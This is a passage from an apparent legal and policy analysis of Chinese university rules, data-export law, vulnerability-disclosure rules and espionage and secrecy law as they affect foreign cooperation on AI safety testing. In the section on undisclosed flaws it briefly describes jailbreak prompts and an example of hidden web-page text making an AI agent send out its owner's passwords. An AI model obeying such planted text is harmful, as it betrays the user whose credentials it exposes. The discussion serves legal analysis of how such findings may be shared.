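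Under the Article 11 exception, the professor organising the event must still fill in the same internal approval form, get the same signatures and send the same memo to university leaders. The international office then stamps a short notice, which the professor must give the Beijing police at least ten days before the event. The foreign group does not need the notarised papers, the written agreement or the proof of funds.

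A university can't limit the powers of the police, so Article 10 protects a professor only as long as the Beijing police accept it, which they probably do. Peking University based its measures partly on operating guidelines for universities that work with overseas NGOs, and the heading of its notice form refers to universities in general. Tsinghua University uses a nearly identical form for short visits from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. The two neighbouring universities are unlikely to have designed the same form separately, and the guidelines are the obvious common source. Police in another province may not offer the same shortcut.

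### One workshop, two sets of paperwork

Suppose a US nonprofit with no office in China wants to hold a one-day workshop at Peking University on June 1, where Chinese and American researchers will try out methods for testing open-weight models. The nonprofit is funded by foundations and also publishes policy papers, so it can't count on Article 53.

In one version, the nonprofit pays for the room, the meals and the students' computing time. It signs an agreement with a computer science professor there that states the workshop's content, place, date and budget. The money must go through the university's account, so the finance office is also involved. If the programme includes a session on AI policy, the social science office may have to approve the workshop as well. The professor needs the police receipt by May 17. To allow time for the police website, the nine approvals and the embassy's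 certification, the two sides would be wise to start in February or March, though there is no published figure for how long the university's part takes.

In the other version, the university pays for everything and invites one of the nonprofit's engineers to give a talk. It signs no agreement with the nonprofit and publishes the proceedings under its own name. The professor still needs the internal approvals, but the police receive only the short notice, by May 22.

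| | The nonprofit pays | The nonprofit sends a guest |
|---|---|---|
| Approval inside the university | Department, research, finance and international offices, university leaders | The same |
| Documents from the nonprofit | Certified proof of legal status, signed agreement, proof of funds | Identity details of the guest and a short description of the group |
| Police procedure | Online review and a visit with originals, complete by May 17 | Short notice by May 22 |
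| Afterwards | Report to the police and the international office by July 1 | Summary to the international office by July 1 |

Small changes could turn the guest visit into an activity that needs filing. If the nonprofit gives the students free credits for a paid model, an official could reasonably call this financial support. The engineer's air fare is a harder case, because the nonprofit would be paying for its own employee rather than for the workshop. A cautious professor would ask the international office or have the university buy the ticket. A joint report with the nonprofit's name on the cover would break the condition on documents. A blog post the engineer writes at home a month later might not break it, since the wording covers documents that come out of the event. The post could still count as publicity under the officials' tests.

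The guest version also limits what the two sides can do. They can discuss methods and perhaps demonstrate a test on a public model, but they can't easily agree in advance to run the same tests for six months and publish the results together, because that requires a contract and a joint publication. Under either version, researchers who want to use unpublished test logs or an unreleased model also face questions of data, secrecy and export control.

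If a team from a US university came instead, Article 2 would exempt the workshop from these measures, so they would not require a police filing or notice. The professor would still need any approval the university requires for foreign exchanges in general. For technical work, a foreign nonprofit may therefore do better to join as a guest and let a university colleague lead, provided the university's role is real. If the nonprofit secretly funds and directs the work through that colleague, the law's ban on disguised funding applies.

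### Foreign money at other universities

Some universities controlled foreign money before the Overseas NGO Law existed. In October 2015, the institution now called Guangdong Polytechnic Normal University issued trial rules on grants from foreign foundations, companies, nonprofits and individuals. The rules start from a slogan that translates roughly as "we lead, it serves our purposes, it benefits us, and it is politically harmless". Staff need permission before they apply for or accept a foreign grant, and must declare any conditions attached to it and where the results will go. The international and research offices review results before the researcher gives them to the foreign funder. A professor there with a foreign grant for model testing would therefore have to submit the test report for review before sharing it with the funder, regardless of whether the police approved the project.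 Sidel's account begins with police pressure, but these rules suggest that the police were adding to controls that universities already had.

South China Agricultural University, in Guangzhou, issued rules on foreign funds on October 30, 2019, citing its own 2018 documents on "political security". The rules encourage normal academic exchange and allow staff to accept money for it from foreign governments, nonprofits and individuals. Article 6 orders staff to refuse any foreign organisation in which "hostile forces" are involved. If such a group is already funding a project, the university must investigate and end the cooperation. The same article bars grants for research on sensitive issues or national security information.

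"Hostile forces" is the Party's term for people and groups it believes are working against its rule. The university does not define the term, list such groups, set a standard of proof or describe an appeal process. Applicants must submit the funder's charter and its reasons for giving the money, and officials judge the funder from these. A foundation that pays for AI safety research and also for human rights work, or for campaigns to restrict chip sales to China, could plausibly fail this check even if its safety grants were purely technical. No published case shows a university applying the phrase to an AI safety funder. In later years, public warnings from the MSS added to the suspicion of foreign funders.

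The university also treats nonprofits more strictly than other foreign partners. A research grant from a foreign company or research institute needs only the research office's approval, and one from a foreign government must also be recorded with the international office. If the funder is a nonprofit, the international office and then the Party committee's office must examine the grant before the research office does. Money that arrives without approval goes back to the sender, and the bank also returns money if the university hasn't filed the contract and other papers in time. An unapproved project doesn't count towards a scholar's research workload.

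At Zhengzhou University of Light Industry, in Henan province, the Party committee itself issued the rules on October 11, 2021. A department must apply 30 days before an activity with a foreign nonprofit, and in most departments the Party organisation reviews the application first. The science or social science office then approves academic events, the Party office approves donations, and the Party committee's office keeps a record of every approval. The university's international office files with the police, a task Peking University leaves to the professor. The university accepts only groups that have registered or filed with the police. This probably means only that work can't begin without a filing, since later articles explain how to file a new activity. Read literally, it would shut out newcomers, because a group without an office in China needs a Chinese partner before it can file.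 The rules repeat the exemption for foreign schools and scientific institutes.

Tsinghua's procedure covers visitors from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan who stay for less than three months or come for a conference. The host applies a month ahead and states whether the visitor works for a nonprofit, whether the visit touches on sensitive questions and who is paying. The department's secrecy officer, the international office and a vice president must approve the application, and the visitor's form has a space for the department's Party secretary to sign. The host also signs a secrecy pledge. A safety researcher from a Hong Kong nonprofit would go through this procedure to give one talk at Tsinghua.

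Sidel's description of Party and security involvement fits Zhengzhou and Tsinghua well, and partly fits South China Agricultural University. He claims more about the exemption than the documents show. Peking University and Zhengzhou both kept it in writing, so if officials there stopped honouring it, they did so through interpretation or unpublished instructions.

### How much exchange survived

These documents come from five of China's roughly 3,000 universities and colleges, and two of the five are in the same province. All five put their rules online, so they may be unusually orderly or unusually open. The documents show that quite different institutions had controls on foreign nonprofits or foreign money by 2021, and the shared form in Beijing makes it likely that many others there had something similar. The documents don't show how often officials refused a project or how many professors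 gave up before applying.

The national filing figures are more informative, though they cover every field and not only universities. By August 2019 foreign groups had carried out 1,963 temporary activities, which The China Project traced to only about 570 organisations. Filings averaged about 760 a year over that period, and later totals from Sidel and Kuo imply 800 to 900 a year since then. Filings therefore kept up through the pandemic, when few foreigners could enter China. But some of the increase may come from universities filing exchanges they once handled under Article 53. That would support Sidel's claim that police control spread but count against his claim that most exchange stopped.

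Individual cases are mixed. ChinaFile's *Thanks to the PSB in Tianjin, a New Registration in Zhejiang* (2019) reports that in May 2019 the education foundation of Nankai University, in Tianjin, gave the local police a banner to thank them for their help. The foundation had worked with more than ten foreign nonprofits over the years on aid for poor students. However, the story comes from the police ministry's own social media posts, which tend to feature good outcomes, and student aid is among the least controversial uses of foreign funding. The University of Pennsylvania also judged that the academic exemption had provided little relief, but it did so when introducing a 2019 talk by Sidel, so its judgment is hardly independent of his.

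In 2021, when the pandemic had closed China's borders, Sidel argued that politics would have prevented much exchange anyway. Nobody could test this at the time, but foreign scholars have visited again since the borders reopened. Peking University's digest for June 2025 lists a lecture by Michael Spence, an American Nobel laureate in economics, and its November issue reports on that year's Beijing Forum, a large international conference. CnAISDA's closed-door evening in Shanghai in July 2026 also had foreign participants. Chinese institutions invited the foreigners to most of these events, which the guest exception favours, so they provide little evidence about projects that a foreign nonprofit pays for.

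Kuo's introduction to his 2025 interview with Sidel is also more moderate than the 2021 essay. It describes a system that shuts down some work and makes room for other work, including technical expertise, and mentions groups that moved activities to neighbouring countries or territories. Sidel's claim therefore seems too strong for academic exchange as a whole. It is more convincing when foreign foundations and think tanks fund projects on sensitive subjects. Whether it applies to AI safety could depend on whether officials see the field as engineering or as security.

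University procedures from the past two years are more general and somewhat more welcoming. Changzhou University, in Jiangsu province, adopted rules in May 2025 to encourage departments to find foreign partners, preferably ones with a higher academic standing than its own. On July 17, 2026, South China Normal University updated its procedure for signing foreign agreements. The department explains the purpose of the cooperation and gives the partner's world ranking, which an independent AI safety group does not have. Lawyers and the relevant offices check the text, and major agreements go to the president's council. Neither document specifically covers overseas NGOs, so neither is evidence that universities have relaxed the older controls on them.

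Peking University's 2020 measures still seem to be in use, since a copy on the website of its School of International Studies has a file name dated September 2024. In November 2025 the university's cybersecurity office was also drafting internal rules on the security of large AI models. A workshop that tests a model on the university's computers might need approval under those rules as well.

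## 2021–2024: data-export rules are written and partly relaxed

Before 2021, the main national limit on sending data abroad applied only to operators of "critical information infrastructure", such as power grids, banks and telecoms networks. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires these operators to store personal information and important data in mainland China and to pass a security assessment before sending any of it abroad. The rule is now Article 39 in *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation of the current text by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Regulators notify the operators they designate but publish no full list, so a foreign partner may not know whether an AI company has been designated.

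Researchers were subject to separate measures on scientific data, which the State Council's General Office issued in March 2018. *科学数据跨境流动治理的现状、思考与展望*, an article by Wang, Zhou and colleagues at the science ministry's evaluation centre, gives the measures' definition of scientific data. It covers data from basic research, applied research and experimental development, and data that researchers gather by observation, survey or testing. The results of a publicly funded model evaluation easily fit this definition. Under Article 14, authors who must give such data to a foreign journal have to deposit it with their own institution first. Article 25 restricts the sharing of data that touches on national security, trade secrets or personal privacy.

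Wang and colleagues distinguish "active" transfers, in which a Chinese institution sends data to someone abroad, from "passive" ones, in which it makes the data public and people abroad download it. Publishing a benchmark such as SALAD-Bench is a passive transfer, while sending private test logs abroad is an active one. The later laws mostly regulate active transfers.

In 2021 the legislature passed two laws that extended the controls to almost everyone. The Data Security Law took effect on September 1 and the Personal Information Protection Law on November 1. The Data Security Law applies to "any information record in electronic or other form", according to DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), so even a handwritten page of test scores is data, but most of its export controls concern only important data. The Personal Information Protection Law protects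 information about identifiable people. The Data Security Law still has its 2021 wording, which HROne checked against the Chinese source in October 2026 for its *China Data Security Law*.

### Important data and who identifies it

The Data Security Law uses the term "important data" without defining it. Under Article 21, officials grade data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that altering, leaking or misusing it would cause. The State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, define important data as data about particular fields, groups or regions, or data of a certain precision and scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety if someone tampered with, leaked or misused it. Stricter rules apply to a higher category, "core" data, which concerns national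 security or the lifelines of the economy.

A national coordinating body oversees the catalogues of important data, and each region and government department draws up a detailed catalogue for its own area. Organisations must identify and declare any important data they hold. To help them, the authorities released a recommended national standard for classifying and grading data, which took effect in October 2024, according to Legal60's *China Releases New Regulation On Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2024).

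For several years, organisations had to declare important data before many departments had defined it. The CAC eased this problem in March 2024 with its *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (translated in full by Hao, 2024). Under Article 2, organisations do not have to seek a security assessment on the grounds that data is important unless a department or region has notified them that it is or has publicly announced this. Xinhua's *China issues regulations on cross-border data flows* (2024) gave the same explanation the day after the release. The 2025 regulations repeat the rule, so it now has the authority of the State Council.

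None of these texts lists AI test results as important data, so a lab can usually treat them as ordinary data unless its department has told it otherwise. But officials can notify a lab privately, and foreign partners have no register to check. Classification can also differ between Chinese institutions. Tsinghua University and CAICT are both members of CnAISDA, but Tsinghua is under the education ministry and CAICT is under the industry ministry, so the same test log could appear in one ministry's catalogue of important data but not in the other's.

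The Chinese text of Article 46 sets fines of up to 1 million yuan for organisations that illegally export important data. In serious cases, the authorities can fine the organisation up to 10 million yuan, close the business, and fine the people responsible up to 1 million yuan. DigiChina's English version omits the higher fine for organisations.

### Three routes out of the country

The CAC defines data exports broadly. In *《数据出境安全评估办法》答记者问* (2022), its published answers to reporters, an official said that data is exported when someone sends or stores it abroad, and also when it stays on a server in China but people abroad can access it. A Shanghai lab that gives a London colleague a password to its test database is exporting the contents, even if the colleague never downloads a file.

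The Personal Information Protection Law created three routes for exporting personal data, as Inside Privacy (2024), a law firm's blog, explains. The CAC then wrote the detailed rules for each:

- In a security assessment, the organisation applies through its provincial cyberspace office and the national CAC decides. The 2022 measures give the CAC 45 working days after it accepts an application, and longer for complicated cases. Approval now lasts three years.
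- A standard contract is a fixed text that the CAC published in February 2023. The Chinese exporter and the foreign recipient both sign it, and the exporter files it with the provincial office. The recipient agrees to accept supervision by Chinese regulators, which a US nonprofit's lawyers may not like.
- For certification, an approved body checks how the exporter and the recipient protect personal data. This suits companies that send data abroad regularly better than it suits partners in a single test.

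Important data always needs the security assessment. For personal data, the route depends on how many people the data describes and whether any of it is "sensitive". Sensitive data includes data about a person's health, religious belief, financial accounts or precise movements, and any data about children under 14.

The first thresholds were strict. From September 2022, an organisation that processed the personal data of more than a million people needed an assessment before exporting any personal data. A company with a popular chatbot would have needed one to send a foreign tester a single user's conversation. Smaller organisations needed an assessment once they had exported the data of 100,000 people, or the sensitive data of 10,000, since January 1 of the previous year. Organisations below all these thresholds still had to use a contract or certification.

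The March 2024 provisions dropped the test based on an organisation's size, raised the main threshold and made the count restart each January. The table shows the rules for organisations that do not run critical infrastructure.

| Data sent abroad | Sept. 2022 to March 2024 | Since March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Important data, any amount | Security assessment | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal data, fewer than 100,000 people | Contract or certification; assessment for organisations with data on over a million people | None of the three |
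| Ordinary personal data, 100,000 to under 1 million people | Security assessment | Contract or certification |
| Ordinary personal data, 1 million people or more | Security assessment | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal data, fewer than 10,000 people | Contract or certification; assessment for organisations with data on over a million people | Contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal data, 10,000 people or more | Security assessment | Security assessment |

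The count covers the whole year but excludes transfers that the provisions exempt for other reasons, such as sending a traveller's details to a foreign hotel to make a booking. If a large company has already exported non-exempt customer records, a small set of chat logs for a safety test could push it over a threshold. Sensitive data has no minimum, so exporting one user's question about an illness is enough to require a contract or certification.

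Even when none of the three routes applies, Article 10 of the provisions still requires the exporter to inform the people concerned, obtain their consent where the law requires it and assess the effect on their privacy. Chatbot users have rarely agreed to let a foreign safety group read their conversations.

### The exemption for academic cooperation

Article 3 of the provisions exempts data that organisations collect or generate in "academic cooperation", international trade, cross-border manufacturing and a few similar activities. Organisations don't have to use any of the three routes to export such data, and WilmerHale (2024), an American law firm, notes that the exemption has no volume limit. A Beijing university could send a foreign partner ten million machine-written test questions without applying to the CAC.

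The exemption covers only data that contains no personal information and no important data. The three routes had only ever applied to those two kinds of data, so for most technical work Article 3 lifts no existing restriction. The CAC confirmed in April 2025 that data outside these two categories can, in principle, flow freely across the border, according to a summary of its guidance by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Article 3 may still help in practice, because a nervous university office can point to a published rule that mentions academic cooperation by name.

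The provisions don't define academic cooperation. A joint evaluation by Peking University and a foreign research group surely counts. A Chinese company that pays a foreign firm to test its model would find that harder to claim, but could probably rely on "international trade" in the same article. In either case, the partners need to remove personal details before they send anything. On a literal reading, a file of synthetic conversations that includes a few real ones doesn't qualify for the exemption.

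Another exemption could help a Chinese lab that does testing for a foreign partner. Under Article 4, personal data collected abroad and sent to China for processing can leave again freely, provided nobody has added personal or important data from China. A foreign developer could send its own users' conversations to Shanghai for analysis and get them back. The developer would still have to follow its own country's privacy law.

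These exemptions concern only the three routes. They don't remove the need for a police filing or permit anyone to send classified information or controlled technology abroad.

### Whether CAISI is a law-enforcement body

Under Article 36 of the Data Security Law, organisations and individuals in China may not give any data stored in the mainland, whether medical records or anonymous test scores, to a foreign country's "justice or law enforcement institutions" unless the Chinese authorities approve. The article doesn't specify which authority would give approval. Offenders face fines of up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million if the consequences are serious, and the responsible staff can be fined too.

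The bar was meant mainly for cases such as a US prosecutor asking a Chinese company for its records. The first draft mentioned only law-enforcement agencies, and legislators added judicial ones later. But Global Law Office (2021), a Chinese law firm, thought a literal reading could cover US courts and any part of the US executive branch, such as the Department of Justice and the securities regulator. CAISI belongs to the executive branch, so on that reading a Chinese professor would need approval to send it any data stored in China.

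A narrower reading seems more natural. CAISI tests models and writes voluntary guidance, but it can't prosecute or fine anyone. Both the firm's examples are agencies that investigate legal violations. The Chinese term for law enforcement, 执法, often includes administrative regulators as well as the police, but even this broader sense doesn't easily include a measurement institute with no regulatory powers.

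CAISI's place in the US government weakens this defence. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose export-control bureau enforces the law and maintains the Entity List. CAISI's mandate also includes working with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. A Chinese official could argue that a lab that gives test logs to CAISI is indirectly giving them to an enforcement agency. An agreement that forbids CAISI to pass the logs on would partly answer this objection, but a Chinese lab could not check whether CAISI complied.

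No Chinese authority has publicly said whether Article 36 covers a foreign government's AI testers, and Jones Day (2021) said that later guidance might not clarify the article. The firm also noted that in July 2021 the CAC and other agencies began investigating a major Chinese technology company, partly over data it had given to foreign authorities. They ordered the company to remove its apps from Chinese app stores before the investigation ended. A lab with a commercial product therefore has reason to ask the authorities before giving data to foreign government testers.

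Article 36 doesn't stop a Chinese lab from sending data to an independent nonprofit, because the nonprofit is neither a court nor an enforcement agency. But if the nonprofit is working for CAISI and both sides know that CAISI will get the results, sending the data raises the same difficulty as giving it to CAISI directly. When CAISI downloads an open-weight model from a public website, no one in China is sending it data.

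### Undisclosed software flaws

In July 2021 the industry ministry, the CAC and the police ministry issued rules on security flaws in "network products", which include hardware and software. The rules took effect that September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, by the lawyers Duan and Xie (2021), sets out the duties of each group the rules cover. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days and fix it promptly. People who look for flaws in other companies' products generally may not publish one before the maker has dealt with it. When they publish a flaw, they must include a remedy, and they may not release tools made for exploiting it.

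The last rule on Duan and Xie's list for these researchers matters most for foreign cooperation. They may not give undisclosed information about a flaw to any organisation or individual abroad except the product's maker. If a Tsinghua team finds a bug in an American company's software, it can tell the company but not an American safety nonprofit, even in confidence and even if the nonprofit would help get the bug fixed.

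The rules were written for ordinary software, a year before ChatGPT came out. Testers of AI models often find attack prompts, sometimes called jailbreaks, which differ from the flaws in ordinary software. No Chinese authority has publicly said whether such a prompt counts as a security flaw in a network product.

An attack prompt may count as a security flaw, since a chatbot is software that people use over a network and the prompt defeats a protection its maker built in. Chinese also uses the same word for safety and security, which makes it easier to treat a safety failure as a security flaw. Chinese authorities do track flaws in AI products. In April 2026 the China National Vulnerability Database reported a surge of AI-related flaws over ten days in late March, according to Trivium China's *China’s vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026). Trivium China connects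 the official concern with OpenClaw, a program that lets AI models act on a user's computer.

However, an ordinary software flaw is a mistake in code or design that lets an intruder do something specific, and the maker can repair it. An attack prompt may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and often there is no single line to correct. Software companies outside China commonly exclude jailbreaks from their flaw-reporting programmes. Linklaters, a British law firm, read "network product provider" fairly narrowly, as suppliers of basic hardware and software for networks. On that reading, some AI developers may not be providers.

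Whether a prompt counts as a flaw probably depends on what it does. If hidden text in a web page makes an AI agent send out its owner's passwords, the result is much the same as an ordinary break-in, and a careful lawyer would treat the text as a flaw. That label is harder to justify when a long role-play gets a chatbot to describe a poison. Many evaluations produce both kinds of prompt, and the testers may not have sorted them when a foreign partner asks for the logs.

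A cautious Chinese team can give the prompt to the developer, wait for a fix, and then publish the finding in China with advice on defending against it. The information is then no longer undisclosed, and the foreign partner can read it. But the partner gets it late, and early warning is much of the reason for sharing attack prompts. For an open-weight model, waiting for a fix may not solve the problem, because people who have already downloaded the old version can keep using it.

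Some prompts can bypass the safeguards on several companies' models. If a team in Shanghai finds one that works on both Claude and a Chinese model, it is allowed to tell Anthropic about the weakness in Claude. But the same message would reveal an undisclosed weakness in the Chinese model to a foreign company that didn't make it. If the prompt counts as a flaw at all, the wording of the exception doesn't cover disclosing the Chinese model's weakness.

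### Scores, prompts, logs and weights

It is roughly clear how the data rules treat the main things that partners in a model test might exchange, though one question about attack prompts remains unanswered.

| Material | Personal data? | Important data? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | No | Only if officials have said so | Free to send |
| Synthetic prompts and the model's replies | Usually not | Only if officials have said so | Free to send, unless they reveal an undisclosed flaw |
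| Real user logs | Yes, often sensitive | Possibly, depending on what users wrote | Consent, and a route that depends on numbers |
| Model weights | Unsettled | Only if officials have said so | Probably none of the three routes; technology-export rules are separate |

Scores are the easiest case, although a department could decide to treat an alarming score as important data or a secret. Until their department decides, the lab's managers have to guess how it would react.

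Testers or other models write synthetic prompts, so the prompts normally don't describe real people. The replies need checking because a model can repeat a person's name, telephone number or address from its training data. Software can find most of these details before the files leave China.

Real user logs are much harder to share. People type their own names, employers and illnesses into chatbots, so deleting the account name isn't enough. The Cybersecurity Law lets companies share user data without consent only if nobody can identify the person from it or restore the missing details. A company that has sent no other sensitive data abroad that year needs a contract or certification to send a foreign partner conversations from 8,000 users, some of whom discuss their health. With 12,000 such users, it needs a security assessment, in which the CAC considers whether the transfer is necessary.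 DLA Piper reported that the 2025 guidance explains how the CAC judges this. A company that could run the same test on invented conversations would struggle to show that it needs to send real ones.

Model weights are data in the broad sense of the Data Security Law, but it is unclear whether they contain personal information. A model that has memorised someone's address can sometimes reproduce it, although nobody can find the address by reading the file. No Chinese authority has publicly decided whether sending such weights abroad counts as exporting personal information. Chinese developers regularly publish weights for anyone to download, which suggests that they don't expect the CAC to treat it that way.

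### Later changes

Local governments have tried to make exports easier. The 2024 provisions let free-trade zones write "negative lists" of data that still needs one of the three routes. Organisations in the zone can export any other data without using those routes. Shanghai published its first list in February 2025, under supervision from Party and national bodies. According to the Shanghai Cyberspace Administration's answers to reporters, *《中国（上海）自由贸易试验区及临港新片区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）》答记者问*, the national data-security coordinating body and the city's Party commission on cyberspace both approved the list, and the city then filed it with the CAC and the National Data Administration. The list covers the Lin-gang area, which also offers to sponsor foreign technology groups, so a foreign evaluator with an office there could benefit from both policies.

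The city of Beijing announced a further plan in April 2026, with 27 new measures. According to the city's official explanation, the plan will promote Beijing's negative list and improve four advice centres for data exporters, including one in Haidian, the district where Peking University and Tsinghua are. The plan is written mainly for businesses, but a university unsure about a set of test logs might get an answer more easily from one of these centres than from the national CAC.

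The national legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective January 1, 2026. A new Article 20 supports AI research and calls for better risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision. It does not give testers a right to share results abroad, and the export rule for critical infrastructure remains. Other changes increase the risk for people who handle security flaws. Article 28 requires anyone who tests network security or publishes flaws to follow state rules. In 2021 Duan and Xie put the largest fine for a researcher who broke the flaw rules at 100,000 yuan. Article 65 of the amended law allows fines of up to 1 million yuan in serious cases, and up to 10 million if the breach causes exceptionally severe harm, such as knocking out critical infrastructure. The flaw rules still apply, and Yin, Deng and colleagues at the law firm Fangda Partners (2026) list them in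 *Cybersecurity 2026* as part of the current system.

Article 77 makes people and organisations outside China liable under Chinese law if they endanger the country's cybersecurity, and lets the police ministry freeze their assets if the consequences are severe. The earlier version covered only attacks on critical infrastructure. A foreign group that tests downloaded weights on its own computers faces little risk under this article. Probing a Chinese company's live service for weaknesses without permission is riskier, so a group planning to do this should get the company's written consent first.

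### The 2026 inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot AI

In September 2026 the CAC reportedly began investigating two leading Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, over data that may have gone to the American company Anthropic. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported the investigation, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, summarised that report for The Next Web but had not confirmed it independently. Neither developer had commented publicly when the reports appeared.

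In a 154-page report published on September 10, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of secretly using its model Claude to improve their own models. This practice, called distillation, involves training one model on another's answers. According to Stan, Anthropic counted about 190 million exchanges, including more than 151 million by Alibaba, about 23 million by Moonshot and more than 12 million by DeepSeek. Anthropic alleged that the companies had passed their own customers' requests to Claude. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

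The CAC seems to have been more interested in what the requests contained than in the copying. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported that some requests came from real users who didn't know where their questions were going, and that some included information related to military sites. The CAC summoned all seven companies, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. Officials questioned staff at both. They had decided on no penalty by September 22. Rahmoune (2026) reported in *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* that other Chinese AI companies began checking their own practices.

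If the reports are right, the case fits the published rules well. A user's question is personal data if it identifies someone, and a question about a military site might be important data or fall into a more tightly restricted category. Sending such a question to a server abroad is an export, even if the sender only wants an answer.

Evaluations often produce thousands of replies, too many for people to read, so testers routinely use a strong model to grade them. A Chinese lab that uses Claude or GPT for this sends every graded conversation abroad. This usually raises no problem under the data rules if the prompts are synthetic, but if the conversations come from real user logs, the lab may need users' consent and one of the three legal routes for exporting personal data, even if it has shared nothing with its foreign partner.

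The inquiry also gives Chinese labs a reason to be careful about what foreign partners publish. Anthropic wrote its report to expose misuse of Claude, but the examples in it led Chinese regulators to examine how the companies handled their own users' data. A joint safety report that quotes real conversations could bring similar scrutiny to a Chinese lab that had taken part willingly. The lab might reasonably ask to check every quotation before publication, or refuse to supply real conversations.

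## 2023–2024: espionage and state-secrets law widens

China's legislature revised the Counter-Espionage Law in April 2023 and the State Secrets Law in February 2024. Breaking either law can mean prison, and a researcher may not know in advance whether a document falls under them. Under the data rules, by contrast, a lab can send most test scores and synthetic prompts abroad, and it usually risks a fine if it makes a mistake.

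### The new definition of espionage

JURIST's *China lawmakers broaden scope of anti-espionage laws* (2023) described the first change, to the anti-espionage law, as extending its coverage from state secrets to any document, data or material the authorities may consider a threat to national security. The change was somewhat smaller, because the 2014 law already covered "intelligence" as well. The current definition is in Article 4, and the official English version is China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023).

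| | 2014 law | 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Protected information | State secrets and intelligence | Also "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests" |
| Ties to a spy agency | Joining one or accepting its tasks | Also "surrendering to" one |
| Cyberattacks | Not listed separately | Attacks for a spy agency on state bodies, organisations that hold secrets, or critical infrastructure |
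| Spying on a third country | Not covered | Covered if a spy agency does it from China or through Chinese citizens and it endangers China's security |

The longer list of protected information matters most to scientists, because this part of the definition applies even when no spy agency is involved. It covers any overseas institution or individual that steals, spies out, buys or illegally provides such material, and anyone they fund or collude with. It can therefore reach a foreign AI safety group and the scientists who receive its grants. Officials would still have to show that the material bears on national security and that someone obtained or provided it unlawfully, but the law has no test for when unclassified data bears on national security.

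The official English translation makes the law look slightly broader than it is. It uses "or" in the phrase about national security or interests, while the Chinese text uses 和, meaning "and". The wording quoted in Hong Kong Free Press' *China's sweeping new anti-espionage law comes into effect* (2023) also uses "and". Under the official English wording, an ordinary commercial interest might be enough for the law to apply.

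Lawyers disagree about how much the revision changed in practice. Hong Kong Free Press reported that the US government, analysts and lawyers found the new wording vague and expected it to give the authorities more leeway. A&O Shearman's *The revised PRC Counter-Espionage Law* points out that an earlier judicial interpretation already let courts punish anyone who passed on unmarked documents and knew or should have known that the contents concerned national security or interests. So even before 2023, a professor could not safely rely on the absence of a "secret" stamp. The revision wrote this risk into the statute and explicitly mentioned data.

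State security officers can also punish espionage that falls short of a crime. Under Article 54, as published by China Daily, they can detain a person for up to 15 days and fine them up to 50,000 yuan. If the person gained 50,000 yuan or more, the fine can reach five times the gain. The maximum penalty for criminal espionage is life in prison or, in the gravest cases, death.

The law lets state security officers inspect a lab's computers and copy its data with approval from a city-level state security official. People questioned in an espionage investigation may not refuse to provide evidence. A foreign nonprofit that lends private test questions to a Beijing lab therefore can't rely on a confidentiality agreement to keep them from the Ministry of State Security. Officers must keep trade secrets and personal information confidential and use what they collect only for counter-espionage work,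 but the nonprofit has no practical way to check whether they do.

### Who can classify research

The basic definition of a state secret has stayed the same since 2010, as NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) shows. A state secret is a matter that bears on national security and interests, is classified through legal procedures, and may be known only to a limited group for a limited time. The revised State Secrets Law, in force since May 1, 2024, lists science and technology among the fields in which secrets arise.

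Central and provincial bodies can classify information at all three levels of secrecy, and city-level bodies at the lower two. Other institutions, including universities, need authorisation. Under the State Council's implementing regulation, in force since September 1, 2024, the authorisation must be in writing, and the institution can't pass it on. Cao (2024), in *New regulations to help protect State secrets*, reported that officials gave the growing digitisation of information as one reason for the new regulation.

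In an institution with this authority, the person handling the matter proposes a secrecy level, a duration and a list of people who may know. A designated official approves or rejects the proposal. An institution without the authority must first protect the information, then ask the body above it to decide.

AI test results may well fall outside the existing lists of secret matters, because the technology changes faster than the lists. Under the regulation, if information seems to meet the legal definition of a state secret but appears on no list, the institution provisionally classifies it, protects it, and reports it to the secrecy administration within ten working days. The administration then has ten working days to decide. A foreign partner could wait about four weeks for results, and its Chinese colleagues might be unable to explain the delay.

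The regulation bars officials from classifying information that the law requires them to publish, and the State Secrets Law provides for discipline when wrongful classification has serious consequences. But leaking a secret can be a crime, so a nervous official has more reason to classify too much than too little.

Scientific and technological secrets have their own rules, which the science ministry and the secrecy administration issued in 2015. Research qualifies as secret if a leak could weaken national defence or public security, reduce China's technological competitiveness, hold back long-term development, or harm the country's reputation and foreign relations. Competitiveness is a broad ground in AI, where Chinese and American companies are racing each other. But the rules bar officials from classifying anything already public in China or abroad. Officials therefore should not be able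 to classify a developer's published weights, though they might be able to classify an unpublished training method.

### Work secrets

The 2024 revision also gave a statutory basis to "work secrets". Article 64 describes them as matters that an institution produces or obtains while carrying out its functions, and that are not state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked. The regulation requires central government bodies to define the work secrets in their own fields and file the lists with the secrecy administration, but not to publish them. A foreign partner therefore can't look up whether a particular kind of test report is on a list.

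Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argued that the revision wasn't meant to increase the risks for people doing business in China. The wording on work secrets partly supports this. Article 64 places the duty to protect them on state bodies and on institutions that deal with state secrets, and under the implementing regulation the penalty for a serious leak is discipline for the staff responsible. A foreign company with no such staff in China faces little risk under Article 64 itself.

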